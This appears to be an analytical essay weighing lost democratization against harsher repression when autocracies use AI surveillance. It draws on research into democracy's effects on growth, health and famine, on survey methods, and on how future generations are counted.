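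Local officials may hide unrest to look competent or exaggerate it to look vigilant. Automation could reduce this distortion because phone records and camera footage reach the capital without passing through those officials. But people still have to teach the system what counts as a threat, and if the police label every petitioner as an extremist, it will learn to flag petitioners as threats.

A harder problem is that many future protesters do not yet know they will protest. The economist Timur Kuran explained part of this with preference falsification, in which people publicly express views they do not hold, usually out of fear. They may join a protest once enough others have.

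Suppose ten people will each protest if a certain number of others already are. That number is 0 for the first person and 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10 for the rest. The first person protests alone, because everyone else needs at least two others to be protesting. If a bad day at work lowers the second person's number from 2 to 1, she joins, then the third person does, and soon nine of the ten are protesting. To predict this, a system with data on all ten would have had to detect one small change in one person's mood.

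AI that reads private messages could detect some of this hidden anger, unless people began to hide it in private too. But once an uprising begins, opponents are no longer rare. If 2 million of 90 million people protested, a 99 percent accurate system would identify 1.98 million of them and wrongly flag 880,000 others. More than two-thirds of the people flagged would be protesters, but no government has enough prison cells to hold everyone on the list.

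### Rulers who accept mistakes

A false alarm matters to a regime only if it harms the regime. Sato describes a woman whom an Iranian court sentenced to death for rebellion after a video trial of less than ten minutes. The evidence was an unpublished audio message and a piece of cloth with a slogan on it. A 1 percent error rate is unlikely to trouble a court like this. By common estimates, China detained around a million people in Xinjiang, out of about 12 million Uyghurs. That is a far larger share than the 1 percent of harmless people flagged in the example.

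A government can also respond mildly to weak suspicion, for example by texting a warning to all 10,098 people on the list. This would cost almost nothing and might frighten the 99 real opponents as much as it annoyed the others. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such fear depends partly on a bluff, because people obey a system they believe detects everything. Public mistakes could expose the bluff. Punishing people at random also gives them less reason to obey, since obedience no longer keeps them safe. But Iran's rulers made many public mistakes in 2026, and most people still stayed at home.

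An AI system can be useful to authorities without predicting anything. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used by police, armed forces and other authorities in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It traces each one from its origins to its current use, using public documents, which are incomplete for secret systems. The researchers expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both, in varying combinations.

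Those features include government records combined and reused for policing or political punishment, gaps in regulation, staff who do not follow the rules for human oversight, and data that mark people as members of vulnerable groups. None of them requires the AI to be accurate. Similarly, according to research on Iran summarised by the trade news site Biometric Update, the state can often identify people without complex face recognition, by combining ordinary camera footage with identity cards, SIM registrations and other records. In Henan, officials already knew who the depositors were and needed only a way to stop them from travelling.

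Surveillance systems can also outlast the rulers who built them. PRIO warns that once a government has linked a face-recognition network to its identity records, the network is hard to remove, whoever is in power. A new democracy may therefore inherit tools that could be used to end democratic rule, which would make it more likely to break down.

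## Is lost democratization the greatest harm?

The estimate of 85 billion lost person-years does not include a value for a year of democracy. Comparing that loss with harsher repression requires judging how different people's lives would be in a democracy and how much the difference matters.

Simple averages overstate the difference democracy makes. International IDEA's *Democracy as engine for social development* (2026) reports that political equality between genders, economic classes and social groups is about 40 to 47 percent higher in democracies. Part of this gap exists by definition, since a country that shuts some groups out of politics counts as less democratic. In the data for 1960 to 2010 from *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019), about 33 children died per 1,000 births in democracies and 77 elsewhere, but average income was also four times as high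 in democracies.

### Income

Acemoglu and colleagues studied 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. Economies tend to shrink shortly before a transition, so an ordinary recovery could be mistaken for a benefit of democracy. To avoid this mistake, their main model predicts a country's income per person from its income in the previous four years, its lasting characteristics and worldwide conditions, and then estimates how much democracy adds to income.

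Democracy adds 0.787 percent in the first year. Each year, about 96.3 percent of the earlier gain carries over and democracy adds the same amount again, so the total approaches

0.787 / (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21 percent

Most of this gain comes within 25 to 30 years. Two other methods gave similar estimates of 20 to 25 percent. One compared countries that became democracies with autocracies that had similar recent economic records. The other used regional waves of democratization, because a single country's economic prospects are unlikely to cause a wave across its region.

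The formula also makes the result fragile, because the long-run effect depends heavily on how much of a gain carries over from year to year. Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, used the same data but let countries respond differently to worldwide growth. In their models, democracy's first-year effect was slightly larger, at 0.9 to 1.5 percent, but only 65 to 84 percent of a gain carried over, so the long-run effect fell to between 4 and 6 percent. They could not confidently distinguish that effect from zero.

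Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, let the effect of democracy differ between countries and found an average gain of about 10 percent. He also showed that the regional-wave result loses statistical significance if one drops 3 to 7 percent of the observations, while his own result survived until he had dropped about a third. The gains appeared to be larger where rulers' mistakes had led to democracy. If better advice from AI prevented such mistakes, it might prevent some of the transitions that help the economy most.

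Sanctions may explain part of democracy's apparent effect on growth. The Cato Institute's *Does democracy enhance economic growth* finds that the effect generally becomes insignificant or negative after allowing for the sanctions that democracies impose on other countries. People would still benefit from a transition that ended sanctions, but the benefit would depend on foreign governments.

Some research, however, suggests that democracy has slowed growth this century. *The Curse of Democracy* (Narita and Sudo, 2021) estimated that a country as democratic as Denmark grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly between 2001 and 2019 than it would have if it had been only as democratic as Mexico. The estimate relies on historical conditions that help predict how democratic a country is now, such as death rates among European settlers. These conditions may affect growth in other ways,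 such as through disease, and Narita and Sudo accept that none of their five methods is ideal. *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita, 2025) found the same pattern in night-time light, which a government cannot falsify as easily as its economic statistics. But both studies compare countries with different histories, so they are weaker evidence about what happens when one country changes its regime.

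Iwasaki's *The Democracy–Growth Nexus Revisited* combines 1,841 estimates from 98 studies published since 2000. After allowing for other factors, the average correlation between democracy and growth was only 0.02 to 0.03. At the higher figure, democracy accounts for about a tenth of 1 percent of the differences in growth that those factors don't explain. A transition to democracy probably makes people somewhat richer, but income is not a strong reason to rank lost democratization above repression.

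### Health, famine and mass killing

The evidence is more consistent for health and peace. *Impact of democracy on economic, human, and societal development* (Lindberg, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research published since 2010 and concluded that democracy improves both, along with growth and gender equality. It found mixed results or no effect for poverty, economic inequality, corruption and education.

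There is still some dispute about whether the health benefits reach the poor. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2006 that democracy had little or no effect on infant and child mortality. He suspected that democracies' extra spending on health mostly helped people who were already better off. Later research on 3.8 million African births, summarised by PoliSciData, used twins to represent high-risk babies. It found that democracy narrowed the gap in infant mortality between twins and single babies, even in comparisons within the same family. This suggests that democracy helps some of the most vulnerable, but it answers Ross only in part, because twins are born to rich and poor parents alike.

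The economist Amartya Sen argued that no major famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a fairly free press, because newspapers report the hunger and the government fears losing the next election. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed perhaps 30 million people while officials hid how bad the harvests were. Critics have suggested exceptions to Sen's rule, such as Malawi in 2002. Sen and Jean Drèze also pointed out that democratic India had a higher normal death rate than China, and that the extra deaths from ordinary hunger and disease matched the famine's toll about every eight years. Voters and journalists seem better at forcing governments to deal with sudden disasters than with chronic ones.

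Autocracies have also committed most mass killings. The political scientist Barbara Harff studied 126 civil wars and regime collapses between 1955 and 1997 and found that autocracies were about three and a half times as likely as democracies to respond with genocide or political mass murder. Most autocracies never do this, so comparing ordinary years would miss much of what democracy protects people from.

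### Whether people in autocracies want democracy

Between 2021 and 2023, the research network Afrobarometer surveyed people in 39 African countries, many of them autocracies, and found that about two-thirds preferred democracy to any other kind of government. Large majorities in China have also told the World Values Survey, an international polling project, that a democratic political system is good.

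People may mean different things by "democracy," however. The political scientists Helen Kirsch and Christian Welzel found that many respondents, especially in autocracies, think obedience to rulers is part of democracy. Most people in China say their country is already democratic, so their approval of democracy isn't necessarily a wish for free elections.

Respondents may also be afraid to answer honestly. A list experiment lets them answer without revealing their individual views. Half see three harmless statements, and the other half see the same three plus "I support the Communist Party". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, about 60 percent support the party.

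Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in China. When asked directly, more than 90 percent of people said they supported the Communist Party, but the list experiments put support at only 50 to 70 percent. Similar experiments in Russia made Vladimir Putin look 10 to 20 points less popular than in ordinary polls, but tests with harmless topics suggested that the method itself lowers the estimates. True support in China may therefore be higher than the list experiments indicate. Support for a ruling party also doesn't show how people would vote if they had a choice.

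These surveys suggest that many people under autocracy want more say over their government, but they don't measure how much people would give up for it. Better surveillance would make that harder to find out, since people who expect a machine to read their replies have more reason to lie.

### Freedom, mistakes and later generations

A transition to democracy could be valuable even if it made nobody richer or healthier. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power over them, however kindly that person uses it, so a slave with a gentle master is still unfree. On this view, people in a mild dictatorship suffer a loss every day, even if the police never trouble them.

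Other philosophers, such as Richard Arneson, value democracy only for its results. The right to vote may seem worth little because one vote almost never decides an election, but a transition also brings freedoms that people can use every day, such as reading a critical newspaper or joining an independent union.

A second argument is that democracies can correct their mistakes more easily. Autocracies correct some of theirs too, as China did when it dropped its Covid lockdowns, but often only after a crisis or the ruler's death. China returned farming to households only after Mao died, nearly two decades after the famine. Voters can also choose bad policies and stick with them, so democracy only makes correction more likely.

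80,000 Hours extends this argument to moral mistakes in its profile of extreme power concentration. Rulers with permanent power might impose their own moral views without ever questioning them, as if the blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. The profile also warns that people willing to seize power may be unusually cruel or selfish, and that secure power would tempt even well-meaning rulers. It cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years. 80,000 Hours considers these specific arguments less robust than the simple intuition that a few people should not control everyone's future.

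The profile is about a world in which a few people make all the important decisions. If today's autocracies merely stayed in power at home, different governments would still hold different values, and people in democracies could keep debating theirs. The danger of a permanent moral mistake would be smaller, though a country of a billion people could still be stuck with one.

The third argument is that a lasting loss affects every later generation. Its strength depends on how one counts people who do not exist yet. Suppose that every country would have had transition and breakdown rates of 2 percent without AI, and that AI permanently stops all transitions.

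| Who counts | Democracy lost by people in today's autocracies |
|---|---|
| Only people alive now | about 60 billion person-years |
| Everyone, with each year counting 2% less than the one before | about 100 billion |
| Everyone, with each year counting 0.1% less than the one before | about 2.9 trillion |
| Everyone equally, for ever | no limit |

*Assumes a constant population of 6 billion, with ages spread evenly from 0 to 75 and everyone living to 75.*

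Many philosophers think it is wrong to give people less weight because they are born later. But there is still good reason to discount future losses somewhat, because a regime that looks permanent might fall. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of it falling each year would reduce an unlimited loss to about 2.9 trillion person-years. The enormous totals therefore require both equal concern for distant generations and great confidence that the regime would last.

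The loss is large even if we count only people alive now. On these assumptions, the average person would lose about 10 years of democracy out of the 37 or 38 years they have left to live.

But if AI also made harsher repression permanent, every later generation would suffer that too, so counting later generations does not necessarily make lost democratization the greater harm.

### Failed transitions and comfortable autocracies

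Many attempts at democracy fail, and some lead to war, as in Syria after the uprising of 2011. Incomplete transitions can also be costly. *The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) estimates that GDP per person is about 20 percent lower in hybrid regimes. AI that prevented uprisings would spare people some of this harm.

The figure of 85 billion person-years already accounts for new democracies that break down, but not for the violence and poverty that failed attempts can bring. That harm is a good reason to count a prevented uprising as a smaller loss than a prevented election, particularly since roughly three-quarters of post-war transitions happened without coercion. But stopping an uprising can also be violent, as when Iran's government killed thousands of people to stop one in January 2026.

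Another objection is that AI could make autocracies rich and fairly comfortable. Some writers on the long-term future observe that most people in Hanoi, the capital of one-party Vietnam, do not feel they are living through a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours accepts that, if the rulers allowed it, AI might make most people richer than the wealthiest people today. It also accepts that some rulers might sincerely want to improve the world.

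The forum post *Democracy and human rights are only associated with higher welfare holding income constant in some countries* gives this objection some support. In its comparison, higher income always went with higher welfare, but more democracy did not consistently do so among countries with similar incomes. However, holding income constant hides any benefit democracy brings by raising income, as the post notes.

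If AI ended poverty under every kind of government, democracy's effects on income, famine and infant deaths would matter much less. The case for it would rest mainly on freedom itself and on protection from a cruel or reckless ruler. People would still need that protection, because those who depended on a ruler's generosity could do little if he or his heirs withdrew it. A future in which every autocracy resembled present-day Hanoi could also be a great loss compared with what its people might otherwise have had, even if none of them considered it a disaster.

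80,000 Hours also considers whether concentrated power might reduce other dangers. A single AI developer would have no rivals to race against, and a single world power would have nobody to fight. Dozens of autocracies that each stayed in power at home would not bring this benefit, since they would still compete with one another and with the remaining democracies.

### When the loss is greater than the repression

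Autocracies are certainly repressing people now, while it is speculative to say that any particular one would have become a democracy without AI. Across 92 autocracies, though, it is fairly safe to expect that some would have. It is less certain that AI would stop them.

We can compare the harms of lost democratization and harsher repression by counting the difference between a year in a typical autocracy today and a year in a democracy as one unit. Suppose AI stops all transitions to democracy and also makes repression harsher, and the harsher repression makes each year worse for the average person by some fraction of a unit. The two harms are equal if that fraction equals the average chance, over the period, that the country would have been a democracy without AI.

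| Transition rate without AI | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| 1% | 5% | 16% | 23% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 9% | 13% | 20% |

*Extra repression, as a share of a unit per person per year, that would be as bad as losing all transitions. The breakdown rate is 2 percent.*

For example, suppose AI led the police to persecute one more person in every hundred, and a year of persecution was ten units worse than an ordinary year under autocracy. The average harm would be a tenth of a unit per person per year. With a transition rate of 2 percent, the added repression would be slightly worse than the lost democracy over ten years, but much less harmful over fifty. With a rate of 0.5 percent, the added repression would still be slightly worse after fifty years.

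The harm from some repression exceeds every figure in the table. For Uyghurs, repression was a greater harm than lost democratization. If about one in twelve Uyghurs was in detention, and a year in detention was ten units worse than a year outside it, the average harm was more than 0.8 units a year, before counting the fear of those still free.

The harm from lost transitions to democracy builds up over time, whereas harsher repression hurts people immediately. But repression may ease once a ruler feels secure. Suppose the harsher repression did each person half a unit of harm a year for twenty years, and repression then returned to its old level. At a transition rate of 2 percent, the total harm from lost democratization would equal the total from the added repression after about forty years.

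All these figures assume that AI stops every transition. If it only lowered the rate from 2 to about 1.7 percent, as in the rough estimate from Chinese policing, extra repression with a harm equal to just 4 percent of a unit would be as bad as the lost democracy over fifty years. Someone who gives AI a one-in-four chance of stopping all transitions, and otherwise expects no effect, should count only a quarter of the lost democracy.

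The method also has the uncomfortable implication that a massacre the size of Iran's in January 2026, repeated every year for fifty years, would be less bad than losing a 2 percent yearly chance of democracy over the same period. This assumes that each person killed lost 45 years of life and that losing a year of life is ten units bad, so 7,000 deaths in a population of 90 million do about 0.04 units of harm per person.

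Many people would take this as a reason to distrust the calculation. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that small benefits to many people cannot simply add up to outweigh a terrible harm to one person. On his view, the killings could be the greater wrong no matter how many people lost their chance of democracy. One reply is that losing political freedom for life is not a small harm, and that a population with no way to remove its rulers may face more massacres.

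The answer therefore differs between countries. V-Dem counts Singapore as an autocracy, but the state there rarely uses violence, so losing the chance of a free election could be almost all of the harm from entrenchment. In North Korea, a transition has been so unlikely and repression is so severe that, for decades, any suffering AI added would probably matter more than the lost chance of democracy.
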